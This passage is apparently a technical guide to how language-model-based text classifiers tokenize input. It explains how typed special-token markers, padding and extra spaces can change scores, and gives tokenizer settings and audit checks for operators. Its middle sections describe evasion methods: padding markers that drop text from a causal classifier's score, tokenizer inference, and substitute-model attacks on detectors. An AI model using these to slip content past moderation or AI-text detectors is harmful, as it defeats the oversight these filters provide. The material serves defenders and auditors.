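# Special tokens and whitespace as attacks on text classifiers

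## How a text classifier turns text into a score

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, abusive or acceptable, human-written or AI-written. Many current classifiers build on a language model, which takes numbers as input, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens and gives each token its number. The classifier computes a score from those numbers. Two texts that look identical to a person can yield different tokens and so different scores. An outsider can cause such a difference by adding an extra space, a character that takes up no width on the screen, or a typed copy of a marker that normally stands for the start, end or padding of a text.

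Small classifiers are still used alongside large language models because they are fast and cheap to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives spam flagging as a typical task and puts the delay of specialised decision models at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 500 milliseconds to 5 seconds for a large language model that writes out its answer. The gap varies with model size, input length and hardware. For detecting AI-written text, *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as the most widely used approach. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on labelled examples.

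### From characters to tokens

Meng and colleagues use the sentence "Different LMs possess different tokenizers." to compare language models (LMs). The classifier receives it as 43 characters, including four spaces and a full stop. Each character has a number in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, but these are not the numbers the model takes as input.

Hugging Face makes software that many developers use to run language models. Its tokenizer documentation, *Crate tokenizers*, lists four steps. A normaliser cleans the text, a pre-tokenizer makes a first split into words (most commonly at whitespace), a tokenization model cuts the words into tokens, and a post-processor adds anything else the language model needs.

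The cleaning step is optional. Hugging Face's *Components* lists lowercasing and four standard Unicode forms as common examples. The Unicode forms handle characters that can be encoded in more than one way, such as "é", which can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent character. Settings differ between models and between versions of the same model. The tokenizer in Hugging Face's *BERT* lowercases its input by default, which also strips accents unless the operator chooses otherwise. The BERT version in the comparison below keeps capitals, so "Different" and "different" have separate numbers.

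The three common families of tokenizer all keep frequent words whole and split rare words into pieces, but they choose the pieces differently. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates this with a toy collection of text in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In the toy collection, "u" and "g" appear next to each other 20 times, so "ug" becomes the first new piece. The next is "un", which occurs 16 times.

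WordPiece also builds its vocabulary up from characters, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of the frequencies of its two parts. For "ug" that gives 20 / (36 × 20), or about 0.028. For "gs" it gives 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.050. WordPiece therefore joins "g" and "s" first, although the pair occurs only five times, because "s" never occurs without a "g" before it.

Unigram starts with a large set of candidate pieces, each with a probability, and removes the least useful ones in rounds, usually 10 to 20 per cent each time. It can remove "pu" because the tokenizer can still split "pug" into "p" and "ug" and "pun" into "p" and "un", but it keeps "ug" because it is used in three words. When a word can be split in several ways, Unigram picks the most probable split.

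BERT, an encoder model from Google, uses WordPiece. RoBERTa, one of BERT's successors, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model that learned to predict the next word, both use BPE. Meng and colleagues give these results for the example sentence:

| Model | Family | Tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | Different, L, ##Ms, possess, different, token, ##izer, ##s, full stop | 14380, 149, 25866, 10192, 1472, 22559, 17260, 1116, 119 |
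| RoBERTa | BPE | Different, ĠL, Ms, Ġpossess, Ġdifferent, Ġtoken, izers, full stop | 44863, 226, 13123, 15256, 430, 19233, 11574, 4 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | Different, ĠL, Ms, Ġpossess, Ġdifferent, Ġtoken, izers, full stop | 40341, 406, 10128, 8588, 1180, 11241, 11341, 13 |

The double hash marks a piece that continues a word, and the letter Ġ stands for a space before the piece. BERT's tokenizer produces nine tokens, while RoBERTa's and GPT-2's each produce eight. RoBERTa and GPT-2 split the sentence at the same places, but none of their token numbers match.

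BERT uses spaces only to separate words and keeps no record of them in its tokens, while GPT-2 includes the space before a word in that word's token. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* gives the example of "Hello world", which becomes the numbers 15496 and 995. Adding one space in front, which a reader would hardly notice, changes the first token, so the model receives 18435 and 995 instead.

The families also handle unseen characters differently. GPT-2 uses a byte-level form of BPE, which starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of from characters, so it can represent any input. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of those 256 values, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text token. BERT's tokenizer can't fall back on bytes, so it replaces a piece outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token.

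### Special tokens, padding and the attention mask

After splitting the text, BERT's tokenizer adds a classification token at the front and a separator token at the end. These special tokens mark structure and don't represent words. Their numbers in Hugging Face's *Glossary* are 101 and 102, so the example sentence becomes eleven numbers: 101, the nine from the table, and 102.

Other special tokens mark the start of a text, its end, an unknown piece or padding, and Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* defines each of them. Not every model has a separate token for each purpose. GPT-2 uses its end-of-text token, number 50256, as its start and unknown tokens too, and has no padding token by default. Every special token also has a written marker, typically a short word in square or angle brackets. Anyone can type those characters into a message, and the tokenizer's settings determine whether they become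 the special token or ordinary pieces of text.

A classifier usually processes several texts together as a batch, in a rectangular array with one row for each text. All rows need the same length, so the tokenizer pads the shorter ones. In Hugging Face's example, "This is a short sequence." comes to 8 tokens and the other text in the batch to 19. The tokenizer fills the shorter row with eleven zeros, because zero is the number of BERT's padding token. The sentence about tokenizers has eleven tokens, so it would need eight padding tokens to reach 19.

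Along with the token numbers, the tokenizer returns an attention mask, which is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The model uses the positions marked with a one and ignores those marked with a zero. For the example sentence in that batch, the mask is eleven ones followed by eight zeros. Without the mask, a message's score would depend on the length of the other messages in its batch. The padding token has an entry in the model's vocabulary like any other token, and the model leaves it out of the calculation because of the mask.

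### From token numbers to a label

The model holds a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and each token number selects a row. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training to reflect how the token behaves in text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adds two more vectors to this one, one for the token's position and one to distinguish the two texts in a pair. In the standard-size BERT every vector has 768 numbers, so the example sentence becomes an 11-by-768 table. Inserting a token adds a row and moves every later token along by one position, which changes those tokens' vectors too. In a long text, it can also push the end past BERT's limit of 512 positions.

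The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in this model. In each layer, attention gives every position a new vector that mixes in information from other positions. For position i, the weight on position j is

weight(i, j) = m(j) · exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ m(k) · exp(s(i, k))

where s(i, j) is a learned measure of how relevant position j is to position i, m(j) is the attention mask, and the sum runs over all positions k that position i may draw on. Where the mask is zero, the weight is zero. Where it is one, the weight is always above zero, and since the weights add up to one, an extra unmasked token takes some weight away from all the others. Even a token without any meaning can therefore move the score.

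In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, each position draws on the text before and after it. In a causal model such as GPT-2, a position draws only on itself and the text before it.

Whether a model is an encoder or a causal model determines its pooling position, the token position whose vector the classifier uses for its score. In an encoder, any position can gather information from the whole text, and by convention the classifier uses the first, which holds the classification token. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes that this one token has to carry all the necessary information from the sequence, and tests whether adding vectors from other layers and positions improves the result. In a causal model, each position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token can draw on the full text. The classifier in Hugging Face's GPT-2 software therefore uses the last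 token that is not padding, or the end of the row if the operator has defined no padding token. Someone who adds text to the end of a message can thus replace the token from which a causal classifier takes its score.

An auditor may meet classifiers built on either bidirectional or causal models. Meng and colleagues, for example, built detectors from BERT and RoBERTa, which are bidirectional, and from GPT-2, which is causal. Devlin and colleagues reported that BERT averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT, a causal model of the same size. The two models also had different training tasks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reading direction.

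The last layer, the classification head, multiplies the pooled vector by a table of weights to get one raw value for each label. The softmax function turns these values into scores that add up to one. With two labels and raw values z₁ and z₀, the score for the first label is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀))), which is 0.5 when the two values are equal. The operator compares the score with a threshold to determine the label.

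The further a text is from the threshold, the harder it is to flip its label. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* runs two sentences through a sentiment classifier. "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." is labelled positive with a score of 0.960, and "I hate this so much!" is labelled negative with a score of 0.999. These scores are close, but the winning label's raw value exceeds the other's by about 3.2 for the first sentence and about 7.5 for the second. With the threshold at 0.5, an edit that moved the raw difference by 4 towards the other label would flip the first sentence's label but not the second's.

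### Three senses of "the same content"

A label flip is a change of label after an edit that leaves the message the same. "The same" can mean that two texts have identical characters, in which case a given tokenizer produces the same tokens. It can also mean that they look the same on screen but have different characters, or that they use different words but mean the same thing to a reader.

| Edit | In the raw text | On a web page | Meaning |
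|---|---|---|---|
| Typed padding marker in angle brackets | Visible | May vanish | Unchanged |
| Extra spaces between words | Visible as a wider gap | Usually shown as one space | Unchanged |
| Zero-width character inside a word | Invisible | Invisible | Unchanged |
| Paraphrase | Visible | Visible | Roughly unchanged |

The padding marker can disappear from a web page because browsers treat a word in angle brackets as a formatting tag and display nothing for tags they don't recognize. The marker appears in full if the site converts the brackets before display, and BERT's marker always appears because it uses square brackets. A zero-width character is a Unicode character that takes up no space, so it is invisible both on the page and in an ordinary text editor. A moderator who reviews messages as they appear on the site may therefore see different text from what the classifier received,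 and would need a record of the raw characters to tell.

### What an outsider wants and what access it takes

Someone outside the organisation that runs a classifier may want to learn about the model or change a label. The access they need depends on their aim.

Numeric scores are the most useful output for learning about the model. In a tokenizer inference attack, an outsider sends pairs of inputs that one particular tokenizer would turn into the same tokens, and checks whether the scores match. If the classifier returns only a label, the outsider can detect a difference only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An outsider who already has the model, such as a detector published by its developer, does not need to infer anything.

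An outsider who wants to change a label is in the strongest position if they have the model, because they can privately try any number of edits and calculate which ones will work. Access to the scores is the next most useful, because they show whether an edit has moved the text towards the threshold even when the label stays the same. Without the model, finding an edit that works can take many attempts. Meng and colleagues found that TextFooler, an older method that queries the detector to find which words to replace, needed 500 to 700 queries for a single text.

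Labels alone give an attacker much less guidance than scores, but the attack is still possible. Meng and colleagues collected a detector's labels for a set of texts, trained a substitute model on them, and used the substitute to plan their edits. With 2,000 queries, they reached about 90 per cent of the success rate that full knowledge of the detector allowed. Their program rewrites wording, so this figure does not apply to attacks that use padding markers or spaces. The method also assumes that the attacker has already identified the type of model from its tokenizer, so identifying the model can help with the attack.

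## Checking whether typed markers become special tokens

BERT's padding marker is `[PAD]`. When a user types it into a message, the tokenizer may convert it to the padding token, which is number 0, or split it into several ordinary tokens. The result depends on the library, its version and its settings. An operator can check by listing the token numbers for a message that contains the marker.

### How a library finds markers

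A tokenizer has a list of marker strings, each with a reserved token ID. It first searches the text for these strings and replaces each match with its ID. It then applies BPE, WordPiece or Unigram only to the text between matches.

The search compares only characters, so a marker that a user types gets the same number as one that the operator's program inserts. For example, if a user adds BERT's padding marker to the end of "Different LMs possess different tokenizers.", Hugging Face's default settings produce the nine numbers given earlier for that sentence, followed by a 0.

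Most published models already have the usual markers on their list of special tokens, and developers can add more. For example, the instructions for tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, show how to add two chat markers, numbered 100264 and 100265, to an existing tokenizer (openSUSE, *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*). A running classifier can therefore have special tokens that are not on the list published with its underlying model.

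Spacing and capitalization can also affect whether a typed marker becomes a special token. Hugging Face lets developers make a marker match only as a separate word, or absorb the spaces on its left or right. Marking a token as special changes how the cleaning step applies to it, so a lowercase copy of a marker may give a different result from the original.

A special token for one tokenizer can be plain text for another. Meng and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa's padding marker, the letters "pad" in angle brackets. RoBERTa's tokenizer turns it into one token, while GPT-2's and BERT's split it into three: an opening bracket, "pad" and a closing bracket. If an operator adds a padding token to GPT-2 with the same spelling, that string becomes a special token for GPT-2 too.

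The same tokenizer can give either result, depending on a setting. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) tested the Hugging Face tokenizer for Phi-3, a small chat model from Microsoft, on the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. By default, the tokenizer returned the single number 32001. With special-token recognition turned off, it returned 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The number 29989 occurs twice because the marker contains two vertical bars.

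### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison was passing on a warning from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy argued that parsing special tokens in the input string is convenient but at worst creates security vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks".

SQL is a language for sending commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting whatever a user typed, such as a name, between two quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats the name as ending there and runs the rest of the input as a command.

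The comparison fits because both systems receive control information and user data in one string. The database gets a command along with the user's name, and the tokenizer gets structural markers along with the user's message. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately. The equivalent for a tokenizer is to insert special tokens by ID number and encode the user's text separately, with marker recognition turned off.

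llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, offers an example of this separation. In the version of its interactive mode shown in *Main+: optionally allow special tokens from user in interactive mode (#7097)*, the program recognises markers in the prefix that the operator sets. A separate setting controls whether it also recognises them in what the user types, and that setting is off by default.

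Separation works only if the system's own markers have reserved token numbers. The language model developer Mistral AI describes an earlier format in which it inserted the start and end tokens by number but encoded the markers around each instruction as ordinary text. Each of those markers took about three tokens, and a user could type the same characters and get the same tokens. Turning off special-token recognition would not have helped, because the genuine markers were plain text too. Mistral AI cites efficiency and security as reasons for using reserved control tokens instead.

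A classifier's response to a recognised marker is learned, so the marker may change the score a lot or hardly at all, whereas a database executes an injected command exactly.

### Defaults and settings in four tools

Hugging Face's library turns typed markers into special tokens by default. The setting that controls this is `split_special_tokens`, which *Utilities for Tokenizers* for version 5.8.1 lists as False by default. When an operator changes it to True, the tokenizer splits a typed start marker into three pieces. Willison dates the setting to version 4.32.0, from August 2023, so a classifier running on an older version does not have it.

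This setting is different from `add_special_tokens`, which controls whether the tokenizer puts its own tokens around the text. Turning off `add_special_tokens` doesn't change how the tokenizer handles markers inside the text. Removing a token's "special" flag doesn't make the tokenizer split it either, because Hugging Face keeps the token on its list of added tokens.

If a program joins a title and a message body with a typed separator marker, `split_special_tokens` splits that separator along with any markers that users type. The operator can avoid this by passing the title and body as two separate texts, so that the tokenizer inserts the separator's token ID directly. Some classifiers use a chat model and build their input with Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` function. Willison suggested that function as a better option but wanted confirmation that it handles typed markers correctly,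 so an operator who relies on it should test it.

tiktoken takes a stricter approach and raises an error if the text contains a marker. *encode method*, the documentation for a version of the library in the Dart programming language, shows the possible results for GPT-2's end-of-text marker. The default is an error. If the caller puts the marker in the set of allowed special tokens, the result is the number 50256. If the caller instead empties the set of disallowed special tokens, the marker becomes ordinary text.

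The error keeps the marker from reaching the model, but it also lets a user make a request fail, so the operator has to decide how to handle a message with no score. Developers can avoid the error by emptying the disallowed set, which makes every marker plain text, or by allowing all special tokens, which lets users insert any of them. tiktoken's `encode_ordinary` function always treats markers as text.

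Software built on tiktoken may make this choice for the operator. A tokenizer in torchtune 0.4, PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models, encodes typed markers as plain text instead of raising an error. The result can also depend on which tiktoken function is called. The changelog in openSUSE's copy of tiktoken lists a fix in version 0.11.0 to how `encode_to_numpy` handled special tokens.

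In SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, the developer chooses whether typed markers become special tokens by defining each marker as a control symbol or a user-defined symbol before training the tokenizer. Both types have a reserved number, but user text can produce only the number of a user-defined symbol. *sentencepiece python module example* demonstrates this with a string containing "this is a test", a separator marker, "hello world" and a classification marker. The string becomes 11 tokens, including the two special ones, when the markers are user-defined symbols, and 18 ordinary pieces when they are control symbols. The notebook recommends control symbols for production use because they stop users from changing the model's behaviour through their input.

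SentencePiece treats start and end markers as control symbols by default, so it splits a typed copy of one into several tokens. Another library can undo this protection when it loads the tokenizer. For example, if Hugging Face's software has the start marker on its own list of special tokens, it turns a typed copy into a single special token unless the operator changes the setting. Operators should therefore test all the software the classifier uses, not just SentencePiece.

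llama.cpp has different defaults in different places. Its server can return the tokens for a text on request, and *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint (#14783)*, a change from July 2025, added a `parse_special` setting to that function. It is on by default, and turning it off makes markers plain text. The command-line tool `llama-tokenize` has an option, `--no-parse-special`, for the same purpose, as Debian (2025) explains in its manual. Other programmers' interfaces to llama.cpp set their own defaults: llama-cpp-d's *tokenize* (2026), for the D programming language, turns recognition on.

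The setting may miss some markers because it only applies to tokens that the model file labels as control tokens. llama.cpp recognises user-defined tokens whether the setting is on or off. *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens (#8228)* corrected the handling of markers that worked like control tokens but were labelled as user-defined. Developers had to convert affected model files again to get the full benefit, so a file converted before the fix can still have the wrong labels after a software update.

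| Tool | Version | Typed marker by default | How to get plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 5.8.1 | One special token | `split_special_tokens=True` |
| tiktoken | 0.12.0 changelog; rules from the undated Dart documentation | Error | Empty the disallowed set and allow no special tokens |
| SentencePiece | 0.1.81, March 2019 | Pieces for a control symbol, one token for a user-defined symbol | Define the marker as a control symbol |
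| llama.cpp server, token-listing function | Change #14783, July 2025 | One special token | `parse_special=false` |
| llama.cpp interactive mode | Change #7097 | Plain text | Keep the default |

The SentencePiece example is more than seven years old, and llama.cpp changes often. Operators can use the table to find which setting to look for, but only a test on the installed version can confirm what that setting does.

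### When one token marks both end of text and padding

GPT-2 has no padding token, so many operators also use its end-of-text token, number 50256, for padding. Someone who trains a new tokenizer with SentencePiece may also have to decide what to use for padding, since SentencePiece doesn't define a padding token by default.

After that change, 50256 can mark the end of a document or fill the empty part of a row. A typed end-of-text marker also becomes 50256 if the tokenizer recognises it. Code that uses only token numbers then can't distinguish between a real document boundary, padding and a typed marker. Hugging Face's GPT-2 classifier pools at the last token that isn't padding, so a typed marker can change which position it uses.

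A separate padding token removes the overlap, but the developer has to add a row for it to the model's table of vectors, which Hugging Face's `resize_token_embeddings` function does. A user could also type the new token's marker, so the operator still needs to turn off recognition of markers in user text either way.

### The token-number check

The check should use the tokenizer as the classifier loads it, with the same library version, settings and encoding function.

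1. List every special or added token in the running tokenizer, with its marker and number.
2. Turn off the automatic addition of special tokens, so that every number in the output comes from the text.
3. Encode each marker alone, inside a sentence and at the end of a sentence.
4. List the token numbers and confirm that none from the user's text is reserved.
5. Repeat the test through the public interface, with automatic special tokens on as usual.

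For BERT's padding marker and the sentence about tokenizers, a failed check would give these results:

| Position of the typed marker | Token numbers if the tokenizer recognises it |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0 |
| After "possess" | 14380, 149, 25866, 10192, **0**, 1472, 22559, 17260, 1116, 119 |
| At the end | 14380, 149, 25866, 10192, 1472, 22559, 17260, 1116, 119, **0** |

If the tokenizer treats the marker as plain text, no row contains a 0, and several ordinary numbers appear in its place. Some markers match only as separate words, so it helps to encode the sentence both with and without a space before the marker.

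Looking up a marker in the vocabulary does not show whether typing it produces the special token. In the SentencePiece example, looking up the separator marker returns 3 whether it is a control symbol or a user-defined one, but typed text becomes token 3 only if the marker is user-defined. Converting the tokens back into text can also mislead, because a marker split into ordinary pieces produces the same visible string as a recognised marker, and SentencePiece's control symbols produce no text.

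A rare symbol can trigger BERT's unknown token, so that token's reserved number can appear even when the text contains no typed marker. An auditor who finds that number should check which characters produced it before counting it as a failure.

`llama-tokenize` prints token IDs with its `--ids` option, and the server software from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, returns them over the network. For "hello world" with the language model Qwen3-8B, the OpenVINO server returns 14990 and 1879. These results apply to the classifier only if it uses the same settings as the tool. For example, llama.cpp's token-listing function recognises markers as special tokens by default, but a classifier on the same server might encode its text with recognition turned off.

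The public interface needs its own test because other software may change the text before the tokenizer receives it. A web form might delete anything in angle brackets or replace the brackets with HTML codes. Either change would alter RoBERTa's `<pad>` but leave BERT's `[PAD]` intact, though a later program might turn the codes back into brackets. The operator should record the exact string the tokenizer receives and the token IDs it produces, and test every route by which text can arrive, including any API that bypasses the web form.

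## How an inserted special token changes the score

A special token that a user inserts into a message can change the score in three ways. It can draw attention away from the words, move the words after it to new positions, or, in a causal classifier, change the pooling position so that the classification head uses a different token's vector. Which of these effects are possible depends on the model and the software around it. For example, a padding token typed into a message for RoBERTa can take attention from the words without changing their positions.

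### Attention

A padding token typed into the text has the same ID as the padding the system adds, but its attention mask value depends on how the software builds the mask.

Software can count the tokens in each text before it adds padding, and put zeros in the attention mask only at the positions it adds. A typed padding token then gets a one, so the model reads it like a word. Software can instead put a zero wherever a token's number matches the padding token's number, which hides typed padding from the model too.

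If a user types a padding marker after "possess" in the sentence about tokenizers, BERT's tokenizer turns the sentence into twelve token numbers, including those for the classification and separator tokens. If the longest text in the batch has 14 tokens, the system adds two padding tokens at the end. A mask built from lengths then has twelve ones followed by two zeros, while a mask built from token numbers also has a zero at the sixth position, where the user typed the marker.

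Hugging Face's tokenizers build the mask from the padding they add, so a padding token typed into the input gets a one, like ordinary text. Hugging Face's code for Gemma 2, a language model from Google, doesn't correct this, because it applies the mask it receives without checking it against the token numbers. If it receives no mask, it lets each position draw on everything before it, including the system's own padding. *Add warning for missing attention mask when pad tokens are detected*, a change to Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, warns operators when the input contains padding but they haven't supplied a mask.

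vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, avoids padding between texts. In its RoBERTa code, vLLM stores the texts of a batch end to end and keeps a record of their lengths. A typed padding token falls inside the recorded length, so it belongs to the text. An operator who prepares batches with their own code may still have built the mask from token numbers, since that takes only one comparison. Printing the mask for a message with a typed padding marker settles the question.

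Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derived a limit on how far readable padding can move the output of attention at one position. They needed it for a theory of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, but the calculation is the same in a classifier:

‖y′ − y‖ ≤ 2C × Zpad / (Zorig + Zpad)

Here y is the output vector before the padding tokens are added, y′ is the output vector after, and the double bars mean vector length. Zorig is the sum of exp(s) over the original tokens, where s is a token's relevance score in the attention formula, and Zpad is the same sum over the padding tokens. The output is a weighted sum of one vector per token, and C is an upper limit on the length of those vectors.

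The fraction is the padding's share of the total attention weight. The new output is a mixture of the old output y and the padding tokens' average vector p, in which p has exactly that share. Subtracting y from the mixture gives

y′ − y = share × (p − y)

Neither p nor y can be longer than C, so they are at most 2C apart, which gives the limit.

Suppose a user adds 10 padding tokens to a message with 50 real tokens, and all 60 are equally relevant. The padding's share is 1/6, so the output can move by at most C/3. If the padding tokens' vectors were all zero, the output would keep its direction and shrink by a sixth.

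Relevance matters as much as the number of tokens. If each padding token's relevance score is 3 below that of a real token, it gets exp(−3), or about 0.05, times as much attention as a real token, and the ten together get 1 per cent of the attention. If each score is 3 above, the ten get 80 per cent.

Tong and colleagues also give a number of padding tokens, m, that is certain to keep the change within a chosen tolerance ε:

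m ≤ exp(Δ) × ε / (2C − ε)

Δ is the gap between the highest relevance score among the original tokens and the highest among the padding tokens. With a gap of 3 and a tolerance of C/5, the formula guarantees safety for only two padding tokens. It is very cautious because it counts only the most relevant original token. With 50 equally relevant original tokens and the same gap, the limit on the output allows 111 padding tokens.

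These formulas describe one attention calculation at one position, and they assume that the original tokens' vectors and relevance scores stay the same. BERT has 12 layers, each with several such calculations, and a change in one layer alters the vectors that the next layer receives. Later layers can enlarge or reduce the change, and the classification head responds only to the part of it that lies along the directions its weights pick out. The formulas therefore show how a meaningless token can move the score, but not whether it will change a given message's label.

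The padding token is also unusual because a model may not have learned to ignore it when it is unmasked. Developers normally mask padding during training, and Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code marks the padding row in the model's table of vectors, so PyTorch doesn't update that row.

An unmasked padding token can influence every position in an encoder, including the classification token at the front, but only the positions after it in a causal model.

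### Positions

GPT-2 has a separate vector for each position in the text, up to 1,024 positions. Hugging Face advises putting padding on the right because padding on the left would take the first positions and push the words to later ones. A padding token typed in the middle of a message also pushes the words after it to later positions.

RoBERTa also has a vector for each position, but its usual code skips padding when counting positions. The version in vLLM's documentation numbers the non-padding tokens in order, starting from 1, and adds the padding token's ID to each number. That ID is 1, so the start token gets position 2 and the first word gets position 3. Every padding token gets position 1, wherever it appears.

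For the example sentence, with a padding marker typed after "possess" and a padding token added to GPT-2's vocabulary, the position numbers are:

| Token | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, with marker | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ms | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| possess | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| typed padding | | 4 | | 1 |
| different | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
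| token | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| izers | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| full stop | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

In GPT-2, the last four tokens get new position vectors, so their relevance scores can also change, and the limit from Tong and colleagues no longer covers the whole effect. In RoBERTa, every real token keeps its position, but the typed token can still reduce the attention on the words. This is because it is counted as padding when positions are assigned but as text in a mask built from lengths.

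RoBERTa skips only the padding token when it numbers positions. A typed end-of-text marker has a different token ID, so it takes up a position and shifts the words after it. A padding marker that the tokenizer splits into ordinary pieces also shifts them. Turning off marker recognition therefore removes the special token but leaves several extra tokens in the message.

The software version can change the result for the same model. Hugging Face's RoBERTa code and Baidu's language library PaddleNLP both derive positions from the token numbers, as the vLLM code above does. By March 2026, vLLM had changed its method. A fix for a server crash by the developer yanghui1-arch (2026) describes code that adds a constant to the ordinary running positions. Under that method, a typed padding token would use up a position, as in GPT-2. An operator who moves a RoBERTa classifier from one library to another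 could get different scores for a message with that token, even if the scores for ordinary messages agree.

Gemma 2 and many other recent models represent position by the distance between two tokens instead of a vector for each position. Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code numbers the tokens in sequence by default and doesn't skip padding. A marker at the front of a message moves every word by one and leaves the distances between words unchanged. A marker in the middle increases the distance between any word before it and any word after it.

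### The pooling position

An encoder such as RoBERTa usually pools at the first token, which the system inserts. vLLM's code finds where each text starts in the batch and takes the vector there, so nothing a user types can move the pooling position. A causal classifier pools near the end of the message, so its software must find where the message ends. Hugging Face's library has used three rules for this, all based on token IDs.

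The count rule counts the non-padding tokens and subtracts one, because positions start at zero. Sun quotes it as `(input_ids != pad).sum(-1) - 1` in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*.

The first-padding rule, used in Hugging Face's older Gemma 2 classifier, takes the position before the first padding token. If the row has no padding, the search for a padding token returns position 0, and subtracting 1 gives −1, which the code converts to the last position in the row.

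The rightmost rule takes the last token in the row that is not padding. Hugging Face's *modeling layers* (2025) applies it by setting the position number of each padding token to zero and choosing the position with the largest number.

All three rules agree on ordinary text with padding on the right. They can disagree when a user types a padding marker in the middle. Take the row a b c P d e f, where P is a typed padding token and the positions run from 0 to 6:

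- The count rule finds six ordinary tokens and subtracts one, which gives position 5, or e.
- The first-padding rule finds P at position 3 and takes position 2, or c.
- The rightmost rule computes 0, 1, 2, 0, 4, 5, 6 and takes position 6, or f.

In a causal model, the vector at e contains no information about f, and the vector at c contains none about d, e or f. Under the first-padding rule, a user who types one padding marker early in a message can therefore keep the rest of it out of the score, while a reader still gets the complete message. Under the count rule, each padding marker typed before the end moves the pooling position back by one token, so excluding a long passage from the score would take many markers.

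The position of the inserted token also affects the score. In the table below, E is an end-of-text token whose ID differs from the padding token's.

| Row | Count rule | First-padding rule | Rightmost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c P d e f | e | c | f |
| a b c d e f P | f | f | f |
| P a b c d e f | e | f | f |
| a b c d e f E | E | E | E |

A padding token at the end of a message does not change the score. All three rules choose f, which attends only to itself and the tokens before it, and these keep their positions. In an encoder, a padding token at the end can change the score because the classification token at the front attends to the whole sequence.

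An end-of-text token added to the end of a message becomes the pooling position under every rule. Its vector can still draw on every word of the message, but the classification head now receives the vector of a token that may never have ended a training example. The score may change less if the classifier was trained on texts that all ended with this token, though the pooling rules alone aren't enough to predict the size of the change.

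If GPT-2's end-of-text token is also the padding token, E and P are the same token, and a typed end-of-text marker behaves like P in the table. It is harmless at the end of a message, but in the middle it can cut off part of the message under the older rules. An auditor therefore can't assume a result from one GPT-2 classifier applies to another without checking the padding setting.

A message's score can also depend on the other messages in its batch. In the row P a b c d e f, the first-padding rule finds P at position 0 and subtracts one to get -1, which refers to the last position, f. If a longer message in the batch makes the system add two padding tokens to the end of this row, the classifier takes its score from the last padding token instead.

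These rules also don't apply if the classifier's configuration defines no padding token. In that case, Hugging Face's code accepts only one text at a time and reads the last position in the row, so it would read a padding token typed at the end. This can happen when the operator has added a padding token to the tokenizer but not to the model's configuration.

### The two fixes in Hugging Face's library

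Hugging Face replaced the older rules because of problems with ordinary padding. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) first changed Gemma, then the library's other sequence classifiers. A reviewer approved the change, number 35911, on 30 January 2025. Its branch name refers to the padding side, and according to a comment in the current code, taking the rightmost non-padding token handles padding on either side.

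The change missed at least one classifier, the one for BioGPT, a causal model that Microsoft trained on biomedical text. It kept the count rule until June 2026, when Sun submitted change 46782. Sun described BioGPT's classification head as the last among the library's causal models to use that rule. When padding was on the left, the classifier used an earlier token than it should have and returned wrong scores without an error message.

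For example, the row P P a b c d e f has six ordinary tokens, so the count rule gives position 5, counting from zero. The two padding tokens in front put d at that position, so the classifier leaves out e and f. This differs from the typed-marker case only in who added the padding.

Both fixes address this as a fault with left padding, and neither mentions markers typed by users. The effects of typed markers described above follow from the arithmetic of the rules. An operator who tests with left padding can miss the problem. In P P a b c d e f, the first-padding rule in the old Gemma 2 code selects the last position, f, which is correct. A classifier with that code would pass the test but still lose d, e and f if a user typed a marker after c.

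The rightmost rule solves the problem of lost words, but it doesn't remove the inserted token's effects on attention or positions. Installations from before the fix still use the old rule, as do models that come with their own copy of the older code. An operator can check which rule is in use by searching the installed model file for the line that selects the pooled score, which is usually stored in a variable called `pooled_logits`.

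### Experiments with readable padding

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a language model reads padding that it should ignore. They tested chat versions of four Llama models from Meta, two Gemma models from Google and four Qwen models from Alibaba. They put between 1 and 128 padding tokens before each prompt, set the attention mask to one for those tokens so that the model would process them, and compared the results with those for the original prompt.

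To measure the change inside a model, they ran 128 prompts with and without padding and compared the vectors at each layer. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged it over all layers and prompts:

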